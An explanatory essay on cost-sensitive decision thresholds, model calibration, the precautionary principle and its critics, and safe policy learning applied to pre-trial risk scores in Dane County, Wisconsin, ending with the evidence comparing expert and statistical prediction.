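# Precaution and humble trust in human and machine judgement

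## Two kinds of mistake and the threshold between them

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers often make decisions about a person using a statistical model that predicts what the person will do. The prediction can be wrong, and so can the human who acts on it. Precautionary decision making and humble trust are two ways of acting when either could be wrong. The first means deciding as if one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. The second, a term from the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, is the practice of doubting one's own trust and distrust of other people. Both use some basic decision theory, which is easiest to explain with a lender choosing whom to give loans.

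Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The loan officer who grants or refuses the loan is the decision maker. The bank is the deployer, the party that puts the model to use and sets the threshold. The threshold is the score or probability above which an applicant gets the loan. The bank bears the loss when a borrower defaults, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal.

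Some applicants would repay and others would default, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. Accepting someone who then defaults is misplaced trust, and refusing someone who would have repaid is misplaced distrust. Statisticians call such mistakes false positives and false negatives, but the two names swap if one calls the opposite event positive. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) call the accepted defaulter a false positive. In *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, Varshney and Varshney (2008) take as their main case a referee judging whether a player committed a foul. The foul is the positive event, so a false positive is an innocent player penalised, which is misplaced distrust.

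### The rule

Let C be the cost of misplaced trust, D the cost of misplaced distrust, and p the probability that a given applicant will repay. Accepting the applicant leads to a loss of C with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is C(1 − p). Refusing leads to a loss of D with probability p, so its expected cost is Dp. Accepting is the cheaper course when C(1 − p) < Dp, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + D).

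The bar depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, it is 50%. If a default costs ten times as much as a lost good customer, it is 10/11, or about 91%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule and shows what C and D have to measure. Each is the difference between the cost of the wrong decision and the cost of the right one for the same applicant. People easily confuse this, as a standard teaching dataset shows. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks and assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad risk, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash where it was, whether or not that person would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal ought to be equal. The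 1 is forgone profit and belongs in the table as a gain from accepting a good risk. This correction changes the bank's accounts but not its threshold, which is still 5/6, or 83%, because the differences are still 5 and 1. Because C and D are differences, their totals can fairly compare two policies for the same set of applicants, but not the bank's results with two different sets.

The costs may also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% of a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Under the rule, the bank should approve a $50 payment if it is at least 77% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be, so it would be right to block many large payments that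 are probably legitimate.

A deployer that never chooses a threshold still uses one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives 50% as the default for a two-way classifier and warns that this is most likely not optimal for the task. Keeping the default amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

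### A worked example

To apply the rule, the bank needs p, which depends on the applicant's score and on the prior, the probability of repayment the bank assigns before it sees the evidence of the particular case. Suppose that half of all applicants would repay and half would default, and that scores in each group follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 2 for those who would repay and on 0 for those who would default.

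A score of x is then e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a repayer as from a defaulter. That ratio is 1 at a score of 1, halfway between the groups, and about 7.4 at a score of 2. Multiplying it by the prior odds of repayment gives the odds for this applicant, and the bank should accept when those odds exceed C/D. If π is the prior probability of repayment, the threshold score is

x = 1 + ½ ln[ (C/D) × (1 − π)/π ].

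The costlier misplaced trust is, or the rarer repayers are, the higher the bar. (The equation in the appendix to *Humble Machines* has the two costs transposed, which would lower the bar as defaults grew more expensive. The figures beside it move the bar the right way.)

When the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1, and the bank refuses about 16% of repayers and accepts about 16% of defaulters. When C is ten times D, the threshold rises to about 2.15. The bank then accepts only 1.6% of defaulters but refuses 56% of repayers, including the typical one with a score of 2. The table gives the numbers per 1,000 applicants and includes some cases with different priors. Costs are in units of D and are calculated from the unrounded counts.

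| Would repay | Bank assumes | C : D | Threshold | Repayers refused | Defaulters accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 : 1 | 1.00 | 79 | 79 | 159 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 : 1 | 2.15 | 280 | 8 | 359 |
| 80% | 80% | 10 : 1 | 1.46 | 235 | 14 | 380 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 : 1 | 2.15 | 448 | 3 | 480 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 : 1 | 0.31 | 36 | 76 | 112 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 : 1 | 1.00 | 127 | 32 | 159 |
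| 50% | 80% | 10 : 1 | 1.46 | 147 | 36 | 509 |

The strict policy makes sense if defaults really do cost ten times as much. In that case, a bank that kept its threshold at 1 would lose about 873 units, compared with 359 under the strict policy. But the strict policy turns away 772 people, 280 of whom would have paid the money back.

### When the prior is wrong

Now suppose 80% of applicants would repay, but the bank still believes that half would. It keeps its threshold at 2.15 when it should have lowered it to 1.46. It refuses about 448 repayers, where a bank with the right prior would refuse about 235, and its total cost is about 480 instead of about 380. For example, it refuses an applicant with a score of 2 because it puts their chance of repaying at 88% and requires 91%, when the true chance is 97%.

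Varshney and Varshney work out the general form of this loss. Once the bank has fixed a threshold, its error rates within each group are fixed too, so its total cost plotted against the true share of repayers is a straight line. The lowest achievable cost is a curve. The line touches the curve only where the assumed prior is the true one, and everywhere else the bank pays more than it had to. The bank loses whether it overrates or underrates its applicants. In the last row of the table it overrates them, and pays 509 where 359 was possible.

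Knowles and colleagues argue that a mistaken prior does more damage when misplaced trust is very costly. In this example it does wrong more people, since the too-gloomy prior adds 213 wrongful refusals at ten to one and 91 at equal costs. But the harm is a smaller proportion of total cost at ten to one (26% against 42%), because refusals already made up much of the strict bank's costs.

They also point out that a pessimistic prior can seem to confirm itself. Developers who believe that many applicants are cheats will take a high refusal rate as a sign that the system works. In the loan example, a bank that believes half its applicants would default expects to turn away 772 in every 1,000. If 80% would repay, it turns away only about 645. This lower refusal rate is evidence against the prior before any loan has come due, provided the bank knows how scores are distributed among those who would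 repay and those who would default. Few deployers know that well, since they see outcomes only for the people they accepted.

### Precautionary and dauntless settings

A setting is precautionary when C is much larger than D, so the decision subject must meet a high threshold to be trusted. The opposite setting, with D much larger than C, is called dauntless. If we swap the costs in the first loan example, so that losing a good customer is ten times as bad as a default, the threshold falls to a score of −0.15. The bank then refuses 1.6% of repayers and accepts 56% of defaulters.

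Knowles and colleagues describe the precautionary setting as presuming a person guilty until proven innocent. Criminal trials aim to do the reverse, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is treated as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Varshney and Varshney brought the word "precautionary" into this literature by naming unequal costs of this kind after the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious harm before there is proof of it. Their later article, *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination* (2017), uses the more exact phrase "precautionary cost settings", which describes a ratio of costs and leaves open whether anyone has good reason to adopt it.

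Most of the moral argument is also about the ratio. The derivation does not limit D to the bank's lost interest. If the bank also counted the harm to the refused applicant, D would be larger and the same formula would give a lower threshold.

### Calibration

So far the bank has known exactly what a score means. A real model supplies its own probability of repayment, and the rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the applicants it puts at 80% should repay. The bank with the wrong prior was miscalibrated because it put at 88% a group of whom 97% would repay.

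*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) contains a theorem that connects calibration to the threshold. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, a person who treats its predictions as correct and picks the best action accordingly does as well as anyone could using those predictions alone, whatever the payoffs. Only a calibrated predictor guarantees this for every possible decision. But the predictions themselves may be poor. A model that gave every applicant in the first example a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated. At ten to one, the bank would refuse all 1,000 of them at a cost of 500 units, compared with 359 using the informative scores.

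Conversely, a model may rank applicants well and still get the probabilities wrong. This is tolerable while costs and the mix of applicants stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that a single fixed threshold needs calibration only at that point, because the order of the scores is enough to decide the cases above and below it. Calibration across the scale becomes useful when costs or the mix of applicants change, because it lets the deployer know where to move the threshold.

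Many models are poorly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) obtained risk scores from two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 31 datasets. The scores often ranked cases sensibly but were consistently too high or too low. In lending, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) tested a credit-risk model on 500 cases and found a calibration error of 0.117, above the limit of 0.05 in its protocol. The model was over-confident at predicted probabilities below about 0.3, where most applications fall, and these faulty probabilities fed directly into the risk band that a loan officer would see. The error came partly from a deliberate trade-off in the training method, which distorts the probability scale to improve ranking of the rarer class.

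*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures the loss from such failures at a gate that either lets a model act or sends the case for review. A wrong action counts as ten units of loss and a review as one. The theoretical threshold is 90%, slightly below 10/11, because a review adds one unit whether or not the model was right. On Portuguese-language items, a calibrated model called Jev had an average loss of 0.248 per item at that threshold, close to the 0.234 it had with a threshold fitted to past data. An uncorrected multilingual model called Laya had a loss of 0.99, hardly better than reviewing everything. Rescaling all of Laya's confidences by one factor reduced its loss to 0.79, so miscalibration explains only part of the gap with Jev.

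Knowles and colleagues argue that a very high bar pushes the decision into the tail of the scores, where weak and possibly spurious correlations dominate. This does not happen in the loan example, where a higher score is always stronger evidence. But real tails contain few cases, so an extremely cautious deployer relies most on the part of the scale it is least able to check. In the same tests, when a wrong action was weighted as heavily as a hundred reviews, a threshold fitted to past data depended on only a few errors. For one version of Laya, the fitted threshold gave a loss of 0.90 per item, against 0.59 for the theoretical one. For another version, the rescaling that was meant to help raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.01.

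### Caution about the person and caution about the machine

A loan officer looking at a score can be wary of the applicant, who may default, or of the model, whose probability may be wrong. Caution about the applicant sets the threshold for approving the loan. Caution about the model affects how much weight to give the score, and the possible errors are over-reliance, which is following a recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting one when it is right. Knowles and colleagues focus on a separate attitude, the distrust of AI felt by the people the decisions are about.

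An officer who doubts the machine may be stricter or more lenient with the applicant, depending on the prior. If a default still costs ten times as much as a lost customer, the rule requires a 91% chance of repayment. For an applicant with a score of 2.5 from a population in which half would repay, the model's evidence raises that chance to 95%, so the rule accepts. An officer who ignores the score is left with 50% and refuses. For an applicant with a score of 0.5 from a population in which 95% would repay, the evidence lowers the chance to about 87%, so the rule refuses. An officer who ignores the score goes back to 95% and grants the loan.

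## The case for precaution

The threshold rule works when we know how bad each of the two mistakes would be and the probability that the decision subject will repay. Often nobody knows the probability. A hospital that buys a new diagnostic model may have no record of how it fails, and a court that relaxes its bail rules has never seen how the people it would newly release behave. The rules known as the precautionary principle apply to such cases. They come from environmental law, where governments had to decide about chemicals and emissions before scientists could agree on the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents these rules as proposals for cases where the stakes are high, important information is missing, and it is unclear how a rational person should decide.

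### Versions of the principle

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a government facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle because it rules out only one reason for delay. A government may still do nothing for other reasons, such as expense.

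The Wingspread Statement, issued at a 1998 conference, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The statement also shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity, who must show that it is safe.

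To see how the two versions differ in lending, suppose nobody knows whether a bank's new scoring model treats some applicants unfairly. Under the Rio version, that ignorance would not excuse the bank from an affordable safeguard such as an audit, but the bank could start using the model. Under the Wingspread version, the bank would first have to show that the model was safe. The burden of proof would then fall on the bank, whereas in the precautionary setting it falls on the applicant.

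Several philosophers have formalized the principle using the maximin rule from decision theory, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others prefer minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a county must decide whether to adopt an untested tool, and we measure the harm to everyone affected in arbitrary units.

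| | Harm if the tool works | Harm if it fails | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present practice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Adopt the tool | 1 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Under maximin the county keeps its present practice, because a worst case of 10 is better than one of 15. Under minimax regret it adopts the tool, because adoption can leave it at most 5 worse off, while keeping the present practice might mean missing an improvement of 9. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Steel regards such conflicts as a serious problem for the principle's defenders, since a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

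### Known risks and unknown probabilities

Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, which leads to absurd results for ordinary loans. The worst outcome of accepting an applicant is a default, and the worst outcome of refusing one is losing a good customer. If a default costs even slightly more than losing a good customer, a bank that follows maximin refuses every applicant who has any chance of defaulting, including one who is 99.9% likely to repay. If a default costs slightly less, the bank accepts everybody. The threshold rule also gives a default more weight when it costs more, but a high enough probability of repayment can outweigh that cost.

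Giving a known risk a heavy weight is therefore different from acting when the probability is unknown. Some cases fall in between. *'We simply do not know'* describes an analyst who can say only that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, and contrasts this with situations in which an analyst cannot give even a range.

Suppose a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer, so the threshold is 91%, and the bank knows only that an applicant's chance of repaying is between 85% and 97%. The threshold falls inside that range, so the rule gives no answer. If a lost customer costs 1 unit, the expected cost is at most 1.5 units for accepting and 0.97 for refusing. A bank that wants the lower worst-case expected cost would refuse. If better data narrowed the range to between 92% and 94%, the maximum would be 0.8 for accepting and 0.94 for refusing, and the same bank would accept.

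This attitude is called ambiguity aversion. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes it from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known exactly. Suppose the bank knows that an applicant has a 93% chance of repaying. Accepting has an expected cost of 0.7 units and refusing 0.93, so a bank following the threshold rule accepts. A risk-avoiding bank might give the 7% chance of default a weight of 12%. Accepting would then count as costing 1.2 units, and the bank would refuse, because refusing never costs more than 1. More data would not change its decision, because it already knows the probability.

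The same paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, a deployer could reasonably remain precautionary about a model it understood perfectly. But the deployer would then have to defend the extra weight as an ethical choice, because it could not justify it by uncertainty about the model. The precautionary lender would have to defend its ratio of ten to one in the same way.

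### The objection that every option carries risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of strong versions of the principle, objects that precautions carry risks too. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it also forbids any precaution that might do so. He argues that people miss this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

If a possible serious harm is enough to rule an option out, a court deciding bail has no options left. A released defendant may assault someone, while a detained defendant may be innocent and may lose a job, a home or custody of a child. A court that uses a risk score may follow a mistaken one, and a court that doesn't use one relies on judges, who also make mistakes.

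A defender could endorse only the weak version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but critics call this version trivial because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions. The combined argument, which Steel calls the dilemma objection, is that the principle is either trivial or incoherent.

Steel finds several existing replies inadequate. One is to set a minimum standard of evidence, so that far-fetched dangers do not count. This removes some conflicts, but the contradiction remains when the harms on both sides meet the standard, as they do in bail decisions. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, giving a surgical patient antibiotics would count as precautionary because it guards against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria would be considered separately. Steel replies that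 nobody has a good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision.

A further reply relies on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that a government acts when it regulates, so this view gives the harms of regulation at least as much weight as the harms of leaving people unprotected. Similarly, a court that detains a defendant does harm itself, while a court that releases one who then assaults someone has failed to prevent harm. On this view a cautious court would lean towards release, whereas "caution" at a bail hearing usually means detention.

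### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's tests

Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, answers the objection by limiting the principle to cases that meet the political philosopher John Rawls's conditions for reasonable use of maximin. The people deciding must lack information about the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt what they have. They must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. The risky options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly qualifies, because some possible outcomes are catastrophic, the probabilities of abrupt change are unknown, and stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production.

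With these limits, maximin no longer forbids everything. Gardiner adds that many critics who think they are attacking the principle are arguing that its conditions do not hold in a particular case.

Few decisions about individuals meet the conditions. A bank can estimate default rates, can survive a default, and cares a great deal about the profit from good loans. In bail cases the possible outcome may be unacceptable, but courts have some idea of its probability. In the 1,891 Wisconsin cases discussed below, 109 defendants, or about 6%, later faced allegations of new violent crime. Courts should also care about a defendant's liberty, which is the gain from release. The conditions fit better when a hospital or court is considering a new model whose failures nobody has studied, whose errors could be disastrous, and which offers only a small improvement on present practice. If the model might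 save many lives, the potential gain is no longer small, and the conditions no longer support maximin.

Steel doubts that Gardiner's approach can be extended to harder cases. Steel's summary of the conditions is stricter than Gardiner's own 2004 wording. It requires that nothing is known about the probabilities and that the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe at minimal cost. Many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so these cases give little help in choosing between the rules when the conditions are relaxed. Sunstein makes the related complaint that real policy usually involves hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's rule captures even the central cases. It offers several precautionary practices from navigation as a better match for our intuitions, and argues that nobody can rank them on a single scale from weak to strong.

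Steel's own answer is to treat the principle as a template with three blanks: how much evidence of harm is needed, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Filling in the blanks gives a version of the principle, which must then meet a requirement of proportionality, made up of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. The overarching requirement is that scientific uncertainty should not become a reason for endless delay.

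The version "if release might lead to serious, irreversible harm, detain the defendant" fails the consistency test. Its general form is to avoid any action that might cause such harm, and detention might cause it too. A court could try a version that requires stronger evidence, in which good evidence that a defendant is likely to commit serious violence justifies supervision in the community. This version can pass because, although supervision is a burden, a court would rarely have good evidence that it was likely to do serious and irreversible harm. If telephone check-ins and weekly visits would both work, the check-ins are preferable because they are more efficient.

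This answers the charge that precaution forbids everything. But the answer depends on how much evidence the court requires, and consistency alone does not settle that, because several standards may be consistent. Steel discusses a long-standing argument in the philosophy of science that how much evidence is enough to accept a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. The threshold rule expresses the same idea in numbers. A court that adopts Steel's version of the principle still has to compare the harm of wrongful detention with the harm of wrongful release.

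### Precaution about algorithms in law and medicine

Lawyers and policy researchers who apply the precautionary principle to algorithms generally treat the system as the source of danger. Mazur (2019), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law*, argues that automated decisions resemble interventions in the natural environment because their effects are hard to foresee and can reach whole communities. The European Union wrote the principle into its environmental policy in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and its courts later extended it to public health. On Mazur's account, the principle might therefore apply if a system that predicts who will need hospital treatment works badly for some groups, because the harm would be a matter of public health. Mazur considers it too far-reaching to treat the digital environment itself as something the principle protects, so the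 argument gives little direct support for precaution about a lending model.

Mazur's proposal is mostly about procedure. In 2000 the European Commission published guidance on applying the precautionary principle, which Mazur divides into four steps. Officials assess the risk and the gaps in knowledge, decide whether the risk is acceptable, compare the consequences of acting and not acting in an open and inclusive process, and choose measures. EU data protection law already covers most of this by requiring organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but Mazur finds that it lacks the open process. Organisations need to consult the people affected only "where appropriate", and they need not publish the result. Mazur suggests including expert bodies and non-governmental organisations and having them consider alternatives to the proposed system.

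Comparing action with inaction also addresses Sunstein's objection in practice, because the comparison includes the risks of the precaution itself. It does not settle how officials should weigh those risks.

The Rathenau Instituut's *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare* examines software that warns doctors of unusual readings or suggests treatments. The institute, a Dutch body that studies technology and society, gives three reasons why the risks are uncertain. Some systems are so complex that they can behave unpredictably. For example, changing a few pixels in a lung scan might make one detect a disease that is not there. Hospitals are complicated too, with changing protocols and staff who use the same system for different purposes. People also disagree about what makes a medical decision good, since it should respect the patient's privacy and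 dignity as well as fit the data. This makes it hard to say when a system is good enough.

The institute concludes that a ban, perhaps a temporary one, is a logical consequence in some cases. It also recommends building transparency into the design, involving doctors and nurses early, and agreeing beforehand on how to judge the system. The factsheet from RECIPES, the EU-funded research project behind the same case study, is more reserved. It finds that the precautionary principle may apply to these systems "only in specific circumstances", and suggests limiting the procedures in which hospitals use them and requiring human oversight of important decisions. It also distinguishes prevention, which is for risks whose outcomes and probabilities people can specify, from precaution, which is for risks where they cannot. On that distinction, the case for a ban should weaken as hospitals learn how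 often a system fails and for whom, and a well-documented failure rate would call for an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

Neither document measures the harm a ban would do. Both acknowledge that decision support may make care faster and more accurate, with fewer human errors. A patient whom a working system would have saved is as much a victim of the wrong decision as a patient harmed by a faulty one. A hospital that bans the system will never find out which patients the system would have saved.

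The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020), which covers algorithmic systems in general, advises member states to take a precautionary approach. It advises them to require the refusal of systems whose use creates a high risk of irreversible damage, or that are so opaque that human control and oversight become impractical. Unlike the first condition, the second requires no evidence of risk. It comes closer to the Wingspread burden of proof, because a deployer should not use a system without showing how people would keep control of it. For risk assessment in the courts, the document recommends great care and respect for the right to a fair trial, but not refusal.

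The Council also argues for more caution about a model than about a single official, because statistical models inevitably make errors, and these harm more people when the model covers more people. In the earlier loan example, an overly pessimistic prior led to 213 extra wrongful refusals per 1,000 applicants. One loan officer using that prior might wrongly refuse a few dozen extra people in a year, while a model using it on 100,000 applicants would wrongly refuse about 21,300. A model's correct decisions also multiply with scale, so scale is mainly a reason to test models carefully before introducing them widely.

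### Safe policy learning

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of caution into a method that an authority can use to improve a decision rule without risking a worse one. The method calculates the worst result that a new rule could have, given the data, and keeps the existing rule unless the new one is guaranteed to do no worse.

Existing rules leave gaps in the evidence. Suppose a rule gives some treatment to everyone who scores 10 or more and nobody else. The authority can see how people who score 12 fare with the treatment and how people who score 7 fare without it. But it has never seen how someone who scores 7 fares with the treatment, and collecting more data under the same rule will not change that.

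The method has four steps:

1. Split the value of the proposed rule into two parts. Where it agrees with the existing rule, the data show the results. Where it differs, the results are unknown.
2. Make an assumption that limits the unknown part. One option is to assume that outcomes change only gradually from one score to the next.
3. Find the worst results that fit both the assumption and the data.
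4. Choose the rule that does best, compared with the existing one, in its own worst case.

In symbols, the authority chooses the rule π that maximises

min over m in M of [ V(π, m) − V(π₀) ].

Here π₀ is the existing rule, V is the expected value of a rule to the authority, m is one account of how people respond to treatment, and M is the set of accounts that fit the data and the assumption. The existing rule is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is zero, so the best candidate's worst-case improvement is at least zero. If every change might make matters worse, the authority keeps the existing rule.

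For example, suppose that 60% of people with a score of 10 do well with the treatment, and that this figure changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. At a score of 7, at least 57% would do well with the treatment. If 55% do well there without it, extending the treatment to them is sure to help. At a score of 4, the figure with treatment could be anywhere from 54% to 66%. If 55% do well there without it, the authority does not extend the treatment to them, even though it might help.

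This caution means forgoing some possible gains. In a simulated example from an early draft of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), the treatment helps everyone, but the existing rule gives it only at scores of 10 and above. The safe rule extends it down to a score of 4 and raises welfare by 2.5%, whereas treating everyone would have raised it by 4.2%.

Real data add sampling error, so the method widens the set M to allow for it. An authority that wants more confidence must use a wider set, which makes harmful changes less likely but also means forgoing more good ones. The guarantee also depends on the assumption in step 2. If outcomes jump between neighbouring scores, the calculated worst case may not be the real one. "Safe" here means safe by the authority's own measure of value. As the published paper acknowledges, the guarantee does not extend to people who would value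 the outcomes differently, and these may well include defendants.

More recent work in *Policy Learning with Abstention* connects guarantees of this kind to rules that may decline to decide some cases.

### What the method changed in the pre-trial rules

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a points system for advising judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people awaiting trial. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime. Defendants with at least 4 points on a scale based on past and present charges get the flag, which automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail with maximum supervision. The data came from a trial in which one judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases.

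The researchers first asked whether the threshold of 4 should move. To raise it, they needed to know the effect of showing the judge an assessment without a flag for people with 4 or 5 points, which had never happened. Among people below 4 points, the estimated effect of showing the assessment hardly varied, changing by at most 0.016 between neighbouring totals. Even after tripling that limit to be careful, they could put fairly tight bounds on the effect at 4 and 5 points. To lower the threshold, they needed to know what a flag would do to people with fewer than 4 points. The data were almost useless for this because the estimated effect of a flag jumped by 0.433 between 5 and 6 points. The method could therefore support flagging fewer people but not more.

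Whether the data supported fewer flags depended on how bad a new violent crime was compared with an unnecessary flag. If the crime was at most seven times as bad, the data supported raising the threshold to at least 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. This held even when the researchers allowed effects to change up to ten times as fast as they had observed. When they allowed changes up to three times as fast, the method returned to the existing threshold of 4 once a violent crime counted as at least thirteen times as bad as an unnecessary flag.

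The trial results explain why such a large change could pass a cautious test. Giving the judge the assessment had no meaningful effect on new violent crime, except among defendants with 6 points. But it raised the use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points for defendants with more than 4 points. So at 5 points, the flag seemed to lead to more cash bail without reducing violence.

The paper leaves the choice of cost ratio to policymakers and the communities affected. It cites a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as between five days and six months in detention. An assault would then be between one sixth and six times as bad as a month in jail, which is within the range where the threshold should rise. But a flag is less serious than a month in jail, so the ratio for a violent crime compared with a flag could be considerably higher.

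The researchers also tried changing the points themselves. For moderate cost ratios, the method gave less weight to earlier violent convictions and to whether the current offence was violent. This result is weaker because it assumes that the factors' effects simply add together, and the researchers found some evidence against that.

The rest of the system stayed as it was. The scores for missing court and for new crime have six levels each, and the data had too little overlap between levels to show what a different score would have done. In the table that turns those scores into a bail recommendation, one part of the relevant area contained only three cases. The researchers stress that failing to find a safe change does not show that the existing rule is good. A precautionary method can leave a bad rule in place because no one could collect the evidence against it while the rule was being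 followed.

### Opposite kinds of caution in the same case

A 25-year-old with another charge pending and one previous conviction, for a violent felony, might be arrested for a violent offence that is not on the list of charges for which the system always recommends cash bail. Under the weights in the 2021 draft, the defendant gets 5 points towards the violence flag: 2 for the current offence, and 1 each for the pending charge, the conviction and the fact that the conviction was for violence. The same record gives a score of 3 for missing court and 4 for new crime. Both are below 5, the level at which the system recommends cash bail, so the recommendation depends entirely on the flag. The system recommends cash bail and maximum supervision if the flag's threshold is 4, but release on a signature, with no money required, if it is 6.

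A judge who is cautious about defendants will follow the flag, because this defendant has a violent record and could badly hurt someone if released. A judge who is cautious about the algorithm will want evidence that the flag prevents violence. The trial found no meaningful effect on violence at 5 points, so this judge will disregard the flag and, with nothing else against the defendant, order release.

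Safe policy learning can support either decision. At a cost ratio of seven or less, it raises the threshold and the system recommends release. At thirteen or more, with the limit on change set at three times the observed figure, it keeps the flag. Caution then favours keeping the algorithm, because the algorithm is the existing practice in Dane County. In a county where judges still decided alone, the starting point would be the judges' own decisions, and supporters of the flag would have to show that introducing it would do no worse. The trial's results at 5 points would provide little evidence for that.

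## The case for following the more accurate judge

A judge who sets aside a risk score out of caution must still decide the case, using only their own prediction. If that prediction is less accurate than the score, some defendants who would have returned to court sit in jail, and other people suffer crimes by defendants whom a judge following the score would have detained. Supporters of statistical prediction therefore deny that human judgement is the safe choice when in doubt. They hold that the more accurate predictor should decide, whether that is a person or a model.

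Around 50,000 people spend time in jail in New York City each year. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) estimates that about 20,000 fewer would have gone to jail if courts had followed an algorithm's predictions, with no rise in missed court dates. The estimate relies on the bail study described below and its assumptions. If it is even roughly right, a city that keeps its old practice as a precaution jails thousands more people each year without improving court attendance.

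This is a claim about prediction only, and it leaves the court to settle the ratio of costs.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a person forms it in their head, and mechanical or statistical when a formula produces it. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl knew of when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 Illinois parolees. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each parolee's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

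In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, even though the experts often had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades using an interview and a set of tests and forms, while the formula used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors were as accurate as the formula for women and less accurate for men.

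The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the formula can do well even if nobody has fitted its weights to data. He used the term "improper linear models" for formulas that add up the relevant factors using such weights. Burgess's count is an example, since it gives every factor a weight of one. These models do well because changing the weights usually makes little difference to the ranking once the right factors are included. A person who weighs the same factors differently from one case to the next loses accuracy.

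Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested this idea on 21 public datasets, including the German credit data. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a rule ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 50%. Rules with at most five factors and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87%. A random forest, which is a much more complex method, averaged 92% using every factor.

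The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared formulas with experts at predicting health and human behaviour, from diagnoses to parole violations. In Grove and Meehl's summary, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two roughly tied in 64. They counted a study as a tie if the gap was smaller than about 50% versus 60% correct. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

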